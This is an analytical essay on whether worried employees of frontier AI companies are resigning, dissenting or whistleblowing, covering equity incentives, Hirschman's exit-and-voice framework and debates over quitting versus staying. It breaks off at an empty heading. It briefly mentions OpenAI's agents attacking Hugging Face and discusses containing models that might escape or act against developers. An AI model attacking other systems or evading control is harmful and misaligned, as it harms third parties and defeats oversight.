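# Whether concerned employees of AI companies are defecting, and whether they can change how the companies handle AI risk

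## Who the insiders are and what counts as defecting

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models are known in the field as frontier AI companies. The list usually includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Some of their employees think the companies are building the technology too fast or with too few constraints. During 2026, several of them said so in public and a few resigned over it. By October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) was describing elite researchers as the leaders of a revolt inside their own companies.

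The insiders are current employees of AI companies and former employees who speak from what they learned on the job. Whether they are defecting has no yes-or-no answer, because the act and the grievance are both loosely defined. "Defecting" could describe a researcher who resigns on social media, or one who signs a petition that her chief executive also supports. People who say they oppose unregulated AI may also have quite different concerns, from human extinction to advertising in chatbots.

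### The people inside the companies

Safety staff study and test for the dangers of AI models and try to reduce them. Capabilities staff make the models more powerful. Policy staff deal with governments and help decide what the company asks of lawmakers. Executives decide what gets trained, released and sold. Safety and capabilities work overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model easier to sell.

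It matters which of these people object. Many safety staff took the job because they already worried about AI, so their alarm is less surprising than alarm from someone hired to make models more capable. But safety staff also tend to see worrying test results first, which is a reason to take them more seriously. If enough capabilities researchers quit, the next model is delayed, whereas the loss of safety researchers may not delay products at all and removes people who might have slowed the company down. Executives can change the policies they worry about. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was not defecting when he wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world".

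The public dissenters so far tend to work on safety. In September 2026 The Irish Times, running a New York Times report, named three current employees who had spoken out after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Two of them, Evan Hubinger at Anthropic and Julie Steele at OpenAI, are safety researchers. Curi's "elite researchers" may well be a broader group, but the term does not distinguish safety researchers from those who make models more capable.

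It is hard to say how many employees share these worries. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, from February 2026, reported that most people at the companies remained optimistic about steering the technology without serious damage. By November the mood seems to have darkened, at least among those who talk to reporters. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarised more than two dozen anonymous interviews by Axios. Rank-and-file staff feared that unreleased models were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and had begun to suspect that their leaders cared more about winning the race. But some researchers held that people would always be able to control the models, while others wanted all new training halted. The people interviewed are a small, self-selected group, and Anthropic alone employs about 5,300 people.

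### What they object to

The gravest fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and nobody can stop them. Hubinger put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. People with this fear often also object to the speed of development, but a researcher might object to the speed alone, thinking the control problem can be solved if companies allow enough time. The remedy on that view is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance across companies and countries.

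Military and surveillance uses raise a different worry, about who commands the model and for what purpose. A perfectly obedient model makes that worry worse. In 2018, Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. OpenAI's partnership with NATO could now draw the same sort of objection. Zvi listed the partnership among the news in November 2026 in *AI #195*, an issue of his weekly newsletter on AI.

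Another concern is manipulation for profit. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, she argued that users had confided in the chatbot to an unprecedented degree and that advertising revenue would push the company to override its own rules.

A company can meet one of these objections without meeting the others. It could drop advertisements and still do nothing about the risk of extinction, or pause the training of new models without restricting how an army uses existing ones.

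An employee can want regulation without opposing her employer. Anthropic itself asks for regulation. But *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, by Wiblin, a podcast host who wants more public pressure on AI companies, describes a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic quietly circulated. In this critic's reading, the Commerce Secretary could halt the training of a model only by personally approving a detailed case and taking it to a single federal court in Washington, and any stop order would lapse after 45 days. States would lose the power to require safety plans or independent evaluations. An Anthropic employee who favours regulation could support that bill or be appalled by it, and she is at odds with the company only if she is appalled.

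### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard vocabulary for discontent inside organisations comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When a firm or institution declines, the people who depend on it can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, argue or organise, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps an unhappy member from leaving at once, and so gives voice time to work.

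The threat of exit strengthens voice, because a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and the organisation keeps those who care less. Management may prefer this. Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman's remark that those who run a "lazy monopoly" can have an interest in giving their more uncomfortable critics a way out, alongside the example of a failing school district that loses its most demanding parents to private schools. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, had a similar concern in September 2026 when she encouraged people still in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

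In his 1974 article, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman revised his earlier view that exit is easy and voice is hard. He now thought that people could find voice rewarding in itself when the public interest was at stake. For example, buyers who find a car ugly choose another, while buyers who find it unsafe speak up. He also conceded that exit can be hard even without loyalty, as when a firm has spent years training a specialised supplier and would have to start again with another. An AI researcher with a safety objection and a large holding of unvested shares fits both conditions, so on Hirschman's account one would expect much voice and little exit.

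I would not lean on that prediction too heavily.

Hirschman was writing mostly about customers, shareholders and suppliers. Voice is riskier for employees, because their employer can dismiss them for complaining.

The 1974 article also describes how exit can fail completely. If unhappy customers move among equally unsatisfactory suppliers, each supplier gains about as many customers as it loses and notices no problem. Researchers who move between frontier companies over safety concerns could likewise have no effect. Exit can also create a competitor. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in January 2021 as a small safety-focused laboratory, and it is now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

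The scheme leaves out two other options. Employees can withhold effort, either by quietly working less hard (which some later researchers added to the scheme as "neglect") or by openly refusing a task. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blog post, describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI's leaders order a switch to a model design that is harder to monitor, and the researchers jointly refuse to build it. Employees can also disclose information. Unlike a complaint, which conveys an opinion that management can ignore, a leaked test result changes what regulators and the public know even if management doesn't respond.

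### From a quiet objection to whistleblowing

The table lists what a worried employee can do, roughly from mildest to strongest. From here on, defection means withdrawing support from the employer by leaving in protest, opposing it in public, refusing work or disclosing its conduct.

| Act | What it involves | Defection? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal objection | Raising a concern with managers, executives or colleagues | No |
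| Letter the employer endorses | Signing a public demand that the company's leaders also support | Doubtful |
| Letter the employer opposes | Signing a public demand that the leaders reject | Yes |
| Public dissent while employed | Criticising the company under one's own name | Yes, if the target is the employer's conduct |
| Refusal of work | Declining a task, alone or with others | Yes |
| Resignation | Leaving without a public explanation | Only if in protest |
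| Public resignation | Leaving and publishing the reasons | Yes |
| Whistleblowing | Reporting dangerous or unlawful conduct | Yes, once the report goes outside the company |

The order reflects how openly each act opposes the company, not how much the employee loses. An employee who resigns silently can forfeit millions of dollars in shares, while one who criticizes the company on social media may lose nothing. Silent resignations are also hard to classify from outside. Two co-founders of xAI left in February 2026 with friendly farewells, but Musk made it sound as though he had pushed them out.

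Public dissent is sometimes hard to classify. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. That view is a criticism of the industry, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has himself argued publicly for slowing down. Whether endorsing it counts as opposing Anthropic depends on what the speaker wants Anthropic to do and whether the company is refusing to do it. Anonymous briefings to journalists are even harder to classify. They count as defecting if they reveal conduct that the company would have kept private, but a source who only describes the mood in the office has not obviously withdrawn support from the company.

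An employer-endorsed letter is also a doubtful case of defection, because the signatory runs little risk and the company may find the letter useful, for instance to press rivals or governments to move first. Altman told OpenAI staff in September 2026 that the company was willing to decelerate alongside rival laboratories, so an employee who asks for a coordinated slowdown is asking for something her employer says it would accept. However, a signature puts both the employee and the company on record, and colleagues can later use the letter to hold the company to it. It seems best to treat such a letter as voice, and to judge whether the signatories defect by what they do if the company fails to follow through. The same test applies to the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development.

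### How company shares tie employees to the employer

Frontier AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. A stock option gives the employee the right to buy a share later at a price set when the company grants the option. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once they meet certain conditions, chiefly staying long enough. Both kinds of award "vest", meaning that the employee earns them gradually, often over about four years at American technology companies. Someone who leaves early normally keeps the vested part and loses the rest.

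Suppose a researcher at Anthropic holds 100,000 options that vest evenly over four years, with an exercise price of $2.91, the average in the company's stock-market filing (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). Anthropic listed at $83 a share on 19 November 2026, so the options would be worth about $8 million before tax. A researcher who resigned after two years would forfeit half of them.

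Actual holdings are often larger. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the staff's combined equity at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. Individual holdings vary widely, and estimates of their distribution differ. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, reported that at least 400 early hires held $100 million or more. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated 600, and thought that about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million. The research firm Sacra estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees held more than $1 million, but it counted only vested equity and used a somewhat lower company valuation. These figures all come from models or investors' estimates because the filing does not disclose individual holdings.

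Whether employees can afford to leave depends more on how much of their equity has vested than on its total value. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports that option holders had $119 billion in paper gains on 30 September 2026. About $73 billion of that had vested, and the other $46 billion or so depended on people staying. Early hires have had the most time to vest and received the cheapest options, so a junior employee who joined in 2023 may be freer to quarrel with the company than a senior one who joined in 2026.

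A coming listing raises the stakes of resigning. Shares in a private company are hard to sell and value, so an employee who leaves a few years before any listing gives up something quite speculative, while one who leaves a few months before can nearly calculate the loss. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reported that Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, said Anthropic had lost very few staff and that they understood what they would forgo by leaving. Few people would also leave if most staff simply liked the company, so his remark is weak evidence that shares were keeping people who wanted to go.

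Employees remain financially tied to Anthropic after its shares are listed. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) reports that employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results. For later sales, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* adds that many must wait 60 days between making the plan and selling. An employee who publicly attacks the company during that time may lower the value of her own shares.

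Employees can have unselfish financial reasons to stay. Anthropic matches donations of vested shares, three to one for employees who joined before 17 May 2024 and who pledge up to half of their holding. For them, a donated share worth $83 yields $332 for charity. An employee who plans to give most of the money away, and who thinks the cause is important, has a reason to stay and vest more shares.

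Unvested shares probably discourage employees from speaking up as well as from leaving, because employees who are dismissed normally lose them too. Once people have vested and sold their shares, the effect may reverse, since someone with several million dollars can do without a salary and risks much less by objecting or resigning. Coxon has pledged to donate his equity. OpenAI's staff may not yet have faced their strongest financial incentive to stay, because as of September 2026 the company was planning to go public within a year.

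## Four views on what concerned employees can achieve

An employee who can afford to resign still has to decide whether resigning would do any good, and people who fear advanced AI give her conflicting advice. Some want her to leave and say why in public, while others want her to stay and use whatever influence she has. A more pessimistic group thinks competition and investors decide what the companies do, so only legislation can restrain them. Some outsiders distrust the warnings themselves. Many people hold parts of several of these views.

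### Leave and say why

The moral argument for leaving is that someone who thinks her work might help to kill everyone should stop doing it unless she has a very good reason to carry on. Zvi defends that position in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* and adds that she should ideally tell everyone else to stop too. The forum post *Do you work at an AI lab?* tells staff at Anthropic, Google, Meta and several other companies that they are clever enough to see through their employers' promises and that they can quit today.

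One of the practical arguments is that employees speed up the danger just by doing their jobs, which is easy to see for capabilities staff. Zvi reported in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in autumn 2026 because his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought progress was already too fast.

Critics argue that safety staff can also speed up the race. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers presented it as a contribution to safety, but it also made chatbots more useful and, the critics say, sped up the race. Defenders of safety work accept the example but argue that the methods that make a model safe depend on how companies build it, so a researcher who refuses to work on anything commercially useful will not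 contribute much to safety either.

Another practical argument is that respected safety researchers give their company credibility. The company can point to them when politicians propose stricter rules, and when it recruits idealistic engineers who might otherwise stay away. So a safety team could do net harm if the company gives it little influence. If the researchers all resigned together and called the race reckless, politicians might stop believing that the company had the problem under control.

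This last step is doubtful, because politicians may not be able to tell who has left. Much ordinary work on getting models to follow instructions looks like safety research to outsiders. Most of the people who do it would stay, and the company could present their work as its safety effort.

A public resignation can also inform outsiders, or make them take more seriously something they already knew a little about. Jacob Coxon announced his departure from Anthropic in his first tweet, which had 140 million views by the next day, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The Singularity Paradox*. Nate Soares had long struggled to get lawmakers to listen to him about AI risk. That autumn he planned a meeting with one member of Congress and about six came, according to an interview that Zvi quotes. But lawmakers were also reacting to the news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face,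 a company that hosts AI models, so Coxon's resignation doesn't account for all of their interest.

The usual objection to quitting is that somebody else will take the job. One reader of *Do you work at an AI lab?*, who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 50 per cent, expected the replacement to be almost as good at capabilities research and to care far less about the risk. The reader wanted worried employees to stay until many of them could demand a pause together. The author replied that the time for a pause had already come and suggested a strike, arguing that a company would hesitate to dismiss striking AI researchers because the press would love the story.

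Some people extend the argument for leaving from employees to whole companies. They want a frontier company to close and announce that nobody knows how to make the technology safe. By their count, at least three companies have said they might prefer to slow down but that others would continue recklessly. They argue that if one of them stopped, coordination would look more feasible, and governments would struggle to ignore a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars that had abandoned its product out of fear.

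The most obvious drawback is that a company careful enough to close would also stop doing safety research. Advocates reply that it could instead spend its whole budget on safety research and on getting rivals to coordinate, and continue until the money ran out. Much of that research can use existing models. Another worry is that outsiders would take the closure of a loss-making company as a sign that the AI bubble was bursting. The closure of OpenAI or Anthropic would be harder to misread this way than that of a smaller firm. A single employee's departure is the easiest to misread, because the company can attribute it to personal reasons.

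#### Staying without working hard

In March 2026, OpenAI had just reached an agreement with the US military after Anthropic refused to go along on ethical grounds, and people were telling OpenAI's staff that they had a duty to quit. *OpenAI employees*, a post on the forum LessWrong that month, proposed an odd variant under which staff only had to stop doing good work. They could overlook bugs, skip the review of AI-written code and take up office politics.

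According to the post, angry customers were cancelling their subscriptions, but most of OpenAI's money came from investors who hoped to profit from replacing workers. An employee therefore had more influence over the company than a customer paying $20 a month. If OpenAI fired her for slacking, she would easily find another job.

Most of the readers who replied objected to the dishonesty. They argued that an employee who secretly works against her employer gives everyone else she deals with a reason to distrust her, and that she could honestly leave instead. Others defended the post. They said an employment contract requires certain work but does not oblige anyone to share the chief executive's goals, and that OpenAI had broken faith first by turning from a philanthropic project into a business. They also said employees can "work to rule", doing only what the contract requires, without lying.

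One commenter on *OpenAI employees* argued that if some employees slack off and others don't, the likely result is a less safe system that arrives no later. This practical objection seems more damaging to me than the moral one, because it holds even for people who think OpenAI deserves no loyalty. The author stood by the main point but admitted to writing the post quickly.

### Stay and press

Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which studies ways of containing AI models that might act against their developers. His *Ten people on the inside* imagines a careless company in a great hurry, with ten employees who take the danger seriously. They have little political capital and can at most make themselves easier for the company to tolerate than to fire.

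That limits the precautions they can propose. These have to use few of the company's resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3 per cent of its computing power. They also can't get in the way of colleagues, who would undo them. Within those limits, the ten could gather evidence that the models are dangerous, make it harder for a model to escape, and research ways to make models more trustworthy. People outside the company could help by developing methods for the ten to use. *Ten people on the inside* concludes that ten such people are "much better than zero".

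Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving companies that have very few safety staff. He doesn't give the same advice about Anthropic, where so many people already want to put reasonable precautions in place that one more adds much less. He thinks Anthropic, the company best known for employing safety researchers, can still be a good place to do research that other companies could use.

His critics doubted that the ten would get much done anywhere. One, drawing on experience at Google, said that almost no useful safety measures leave other people's work undisturbed, and estimated the team's share of computing power at 0.3 per cent. Another pointed out that 3 per cent would probably exceed what OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, a safety group that it later disbanded. The company might also keep the ten away from the relevant projects, or decide that people who worry about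 AI cause trouble and stop hiring them.

The reply was that some precautions are useful for other reasons too. For instance, a company might want to monitor how its own staff use its models. The critic with experience at Google conceded that a team could probably check records of that use after the fact without disrupting much, and that 0.3 per cent of the computing power would still allow useful research. The remaining disagreement is about how much ten people could do, which depends partly on who they are. Several participants thought ten politically skilled employees might achieve something but ten randomly chosen safety researchers probably would not.

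Shlegeris's ten employees avoid drawing attention to themselves, whereas Wiblin, who works for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wants employees to object loudly, and sometimes to quit and speak out. He thinks this works partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people.

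Wiblin cites Anthropic's draft federal bill as a case where staff should speak up. After heavy criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part overriding state laws. But Wiblin says it offered only to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, and states would still be unable to halt the training of a model. It is hard to say how much employees contributed to this partial concession, since outsiders were also attacking the bill at the time.

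The case for staying is older than the current worries about AI. *Should Big Tech Whistleblowers Quit Their Jobs?*, a 2020 newsletter article, relies on a classification of workplace dissent by William Gorden, a professor at Kent State University. Managers see an employee who speaks up internally as active and constructive, so they are inclined to listen, but if she quits they see her as active and destructive, and her message tends to get lost. The investor Roy Bahat told the newsletter's podcast that employees were the only group with real leverage over the large technology companies.

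The article's own example is less encouraging. Tim Bray, a vice-president at Amazon, resigned after the company fired employees who had spoken up for its warehouse workers. The article suggests that his earlier discussions with management probably had more effect than his resignation, but even after those discussions he felt he had to leave.

Pamela Mishkin advises employees to think about how to use leverage by staying, which raises the question of what leverage they have. The forum post *What if AI safety employees unionised* notes that resigning destroys an employee's bargaining power, but that talking to senior managers doesn't seem to have moved the companies much. She needs a form of pressure that is stronger than complaining but doesn't use up her influence all at once. She could threaten to quit unless the company gives her what she wants, an option Astral Codex Ten mentions, or she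 could join colleagues in refusing work.

Another objection is that the job may change employees' views before they can change the company. One forum participant described a friend who had decided, after careful thought about the ethics, that working at OpenAI was worthwhile. A few months after leaving, the friend was aghast at concerns they had previously dismissed. An employer can encourage this change in views by getting staff to ask whether a project could ever help safety, since almost any project could. A junior engineer can also refuse only so many assignments before she loses her job.

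People who favour staying answer that safety staff are useful even if they lose most of the arguments. They talk informally with capabilities researchers and know what is going on. They can also create a record of internal warnings or report serious misconduct that an outsider would never see. The 2024 forum thread *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI* counted seven safety-focused departures in the months after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, and one participant regretted losing people who could have raised concerns "when things really heat up". This argument for staying works only if somebody eventually does raise the alarm, and critics reasonably ask what the people who stayed are waiting for.

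### The autumn 2026 dispute over quitting

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, brought the two sides into direct conflict in an essay called "Against SURA". SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", which he used to mean that companies worried about AI should stop building it even if rivals carry on, worried employees should quit whatever their role, and worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress without waiting for others. In November he wrote that "the latest argument" about quitting or staying had not resolved the dispute but had put him in touch with organisers on both sides.

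Alexander wants a global pause. In Zvi's summary of the essay, Alexander calls seeking one Plan A and groups everything else under Plan C, in which the companies keep building the technology while trying to make it safe. Plan A is better but probably won't happen, so many of the futures in which humanity survives involve Plan C. In those futures, it matters a great deal whether the companies employ people who care about safety. If telling all such people to leave makes a pause more likely at all, it does so by wrecking Plan C.

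Zvi, who disagrees with most of the essay, calls the point about Plan A's poor prospects its strongest. His best reply is that although humanity as a whole should prepare for both outcomes, it doesn't follow that each employee must. A mass departure of safety staff would damage Plan C, but a single public resignation might do it very little harm while drawing attention to the danger, and could even help both plans.

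He also rejects the excuse that somebody else would do the harmful work anyway. Alexander had apparently compared building frontier AI with using it. Zvi finds this appalling, because one customer's payments add almost nothing to the danger compared with building the technology.

Much of the dispute is about how well Plan C would go. In an exchange with Oliver Habryka that Zvi reproduces, Alexander gave a really good version of the plan a 90 per cent or greater chance of success. He started from his overall estimate of a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe and reasoned that the risk would be a little less than half as high in a much better-run world. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve the problem alone with a lead of six to twelve months. Zvi is unsure. He thinks Plan C might work in principle, but that the companies, judging by their current performance, would very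 likely carry it out badly.

If Habryka is right, a safety researcher inside a company is probably accomplishing little, and any extra time her resignation could gain is very valuable. Alexander's view implies that she may instead be doing some of the most useful work available. But his 90 per cent figure applies only to an unusually good version of the plan, and an employee has to judge the company she works for.

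The two writers disagree less than they seem to. Both support a global pause, and Alexander objects mainly to people who promote unilateral stopping as the only strategy, or nearly the only one. Zvi says few people hold the extreme version of that view.

### Only the law can restrain the companies

Employees who persuade one company to slow down don't change its competitors' incentives, so those competitors may overtake it. Alberto describes the industry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by competing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody competed. He says each new company exists to stop an untrustworthy rival from winning: OpenAI was meant to stop DeepMind, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and xAI to stop Anthropic.

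Investors limit the companies' choices too. In the 2024 thread about Sutskever's departure, one participant said that the beliefs of a company's leaders matter most. Another doubted this, because the companies were growing so large and needed so much money. *OpenAI defected but we can take honest actions*, also from 2024, treated this dependence on money as a weakness that outsiders could exploit. OpenAI expected to lose $5 billion that year and had to raise more money about every ten months, so concerned communities could threaten it by holding it legally liable for harm. Those figures are long out of date, and Anthropic's stock-market listing has since given it a new source of money and new shareholders to satisfy.

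Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, argued in June 2024 that voluntary commitments are a poor substitute for law. AI companies mostly relied on such commitments to reassure people, he said, but the public had no good way to tell whether a company was keeping them, and the company had no incentive to be open about it. He was commenting on an open letter in which current and former AI company staff called for a "right to warn" the public. Futurism covered the letter in *OpenAI Insiders Say They're Being Silenced About Danger*.

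Hilton still saw a role for insiders. He wanted companies to let employees speak without retaliation, so that somebody could check the companies' promises. Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Staffers Implore Courts to Block What It's Trying to Do*, describes a group of other former OpenAI employees who joined activists in asking the authorities to intervene against the company's move away from its non-profit origins. People like these don't expect to persuade the company, but they think an insider's testimony might persuade a court or a legislature.

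Pessimism about the companies is a stronger argument against staying than against leaving. If competition determines what managers do, trying to persuade them privately is mostly wasted effort, but resigning publicly could still help if it alarms lawmakers.

The main objection is that legislation is slow. Wiblin argues that events are moving so fast that there often won't be time to wait for governments, so people need a way to use public and expert outrage immediately. The natural reply is that a company can abandon a concession once the outrage has passed, whereas a law stays in force. But a law can also be weak from the start, as Wiblin thinks Anthropic's draft would have been, and insiders are well placed to notice such weaknesses early.

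Astral Codex Ten answers the claim that executives are not free to act differently. It suggests that employees at rival companies might be able to make agreements that their employers could not make without trouble from competition law. Alexander admits that some of these agreements may be only borderline legal.

### Distrust of the warnings

Some critics think that talk of catastrophe exaggerates what AI can do, and that this helps the companies attract investors by making their products seem more powerful. On the left this is called "criti-hype", which Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) explains as criticism that inflates AI's power to the benefit of large technology companies. Others suspect that established companies are attempting regulatory capture by encouraging rules that suit them.

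Departing employees may also have something to sell. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was "in peril". In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Landymore complained that the letter contained almost no specifics, and added that such resignations often advertise the person leaving or a new company that promises to be safer. Sharma seems a poor example of this, since he said he hoped to study poetry.

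Zvi has a good reply to the marketing theory. He says current employees rarely give interviews about the risk of extinction because the companies discourage it, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission. A company that wanted to spread the message would not do that, and its most worried employees would not feel they had to resign to talk. The discouragement doesn't silence everyone, since Evan Hubinger made public statements while at Anthropic. Still, people who give up well-paid jobs to deliver a warning probably believe it.

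The warning could still be false, because sincere people can be wrong about AI. A company can also profit from a fear that its employees honestly hold. The argument is a weaker defense of chief executives, who can warn about the technology without giving up anything.

Other critics accept the danger but distrust the companies that describe it. On 14 September 2026, after the heads of frontier companies had called for a "pause", the digital rights group Fight for the Future published a statement titled *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*. Leigh Phillips takes a similar position in Jacobin. He criticises people on the left who dismiss the risk as hype or treat whistleblowers as just more "tech bros", and wants both organised labour and state regulation to put pressure on the companies.

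These critics think an employee's evidence about a model can be valuable even if her employer's proposed remedy is not. Anthropic's draft bill, as Wiblin describes it, shows why they might separate the two. But outsiders learn about unreleased models mostly from the companies and their staff, so they cannot easily accept the facts without the framing. William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee who backed the 2024 letter, said that the people who knew most about the risks were not fully free to speak because of possible retaliation and broad confidentiality agreements. If that is still true, the companies have had some chance to influence what the public hears about the danger.

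### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is moral, and evidence won't settle it. But each view also depends on claims that people can check, including whether employees are leaving over safety. Alberto believes that many people have left the industry for Coxon's reasons without attracting attention, because reporters prefer stories about researchers moving from one famous company to another. Shlegeris has talked to many people who left because they thought their company was not cautious enough. He says most of them found the company unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, and most have not directly criticised it since. Another participant in that discussion counted about six people who had used their departures to criticise OpenAI's attitude to risk. If most worried employees leave quietly, other people learn little from their departures.

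The value of their labour is also in dispute. Astral Codex Ten describes good AI researchers as nearly irreplaceable and worth tens of millions of dollars each, but warns that AI systems able to do AI research could start making them obsolete as soon as 2027. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* makes a similar claim about timing. If they are right, an employee who saves her influence for a later crisis may have none left when it comes.

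Wiblin calls the results of past pressure "pretty remarkable" for the modest effort involved, while *What if AI safety employees unionised* says that raising concerns with managers has had little effect. Both could be right if companies respond to public embarrassment but ignore private persuasion. In that case, whether employees quit or stay may matter less than whether they are willing to object in public.

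It is unclear whether she can do that and keep her job. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and the two sides dispute the reasons. Staff would have less need to resign if they could criticise the company safely, and those who now expect to lose their jobs for speaking may say nothing until they have left.

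## Are concerned employees leaving or withdrawing support?

Some are, but very few compared with the number who stay. Since the spring of 2024, roughly a dozen people have left frontier AI companies and publicly criticised them over AI's dangers or uses, while Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 staff. The clearest exception is a group of about 30 long-term safety specialists at OpenAI, nearly half of whom left within months of one another. Many more employees have signed petitions and kept their jobs.

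The table lists the best-known departures. A resignation counts as a protest here only if the person published reasons for leaving that criticise the employer's own conduct, not just general alarm about AI.

| Who | Left | Work | Reason given | Protest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | April 2024 | Governance research | OpenAI was not ready for the AI it was close to building | Yes |
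| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Co-led the Superalignment team | Safety had lost out to products | Yes |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | May 2024 | Chief scientist | No public criticism | No |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI | Late 2024 | Safety research | The race between companies and countries | Partly |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | Led safeguards research | No single reason | Unclear |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | February 2026 | Research | Advertising in ChatGPT | Yes |
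| Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, xAI | February 2026 | Co-founders | Friendly farewells | No |
| Aleksander Madry, OpenAI | May 2026 | Research on AI reasoning | Wanted to work on AI's economic uses | No |
| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind | July 2026 | Safety research | A Pentagon contract | Yes |
| Shaya Zarkesh, Anthropic | August 2026 | Research infrastructure | Doubted that Anthropic made the world better off | Yes, three months later |
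| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Model training | A reckless race | Yes |
| David Robinson, OpenAI | October 2026 | Safety reports | Too little care | Yes |
| Robert O'Callahan, Google | Autumn 2026 | Chip design | AI progress was already too fast | Yes |

Eight of these 14 people fit the definition. A few people outside this group who left OpenAI in 2024 might also fit, depending on how one reads their farewell messages.

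### OpenAI's safety staff in 2024

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. Because the company kept buying more, that amount became a smaller share of its total. If the total grew fivefold, for instance, the share would fall to 4 per cent. Safety researchers who discussed the promise later said that OpenAI did not keep even this promise.

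Sutskever and Leike co-led the team and resigned in May 2024. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025), he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time. OpenAI dissolved the team after he left.

Kokotajlo, who had resigned a month before them, later told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 remained by August 2024. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products. He also complained that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research on AGI risk it published.

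This estimate comes from one critic, Kokotajlo, four months after he left OpenAI. He suspected that the others had left for reasons like his own, but he could not speak for all of them. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who also left, said publicly that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason. Still, the losses look unusually high unless the estimate is badly wrong. Even if Kokotajlo counted four people too many, ten had left, whereas a group of 30 would lose about three a year if annual turnover were 10 per cent.

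The number of departures is also a poor measure of how much safety work stopped. Some of the remaining Superalignment staff moved to teams where they could continue similar projects, and other OpenAI employees worked on the safety of existing models. A company can also shrink a safety effort without anyone resigning. In mid-2024, OpenAI moved Madry from head of its Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, to work on AI reasoning, so he would not be counted among that year's departures.

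The following winter, people still disagreed about how many of the 2024 departures were protests. In the online discussion that produced the count of about six public critics of OpenAI, another safety researcher thought that only one or two safety staff had ever quit a leading company to protest against its safety policies. The two were partly counting different things, since a person can leave for several reasons and still protest as they go.

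One of the former employees under discussion then joined in, saying he had left partly because he found OpenAI's leadership untrustworthy, but that its safety policies had not been a significant factor. If they had been, he said, he would have found out what security measures the company had and objected to specific ones internally before leaving. A count of people who resigned over safety policies would omit him, though distrust of the leadership is arguably the more serious complaint.

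Adler's case is ambiguous in another way, because an employee could say nearly everything he said without criticising their employer. He announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI late the previous year, after four years there, and called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble". Most of what he said was about competition. He argued that even a company that wanted to develop AGI responsibly would face rivals who cut corners, and he hoped that companies would be candid about the regulation needed to stop this.

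### The departures of 2026

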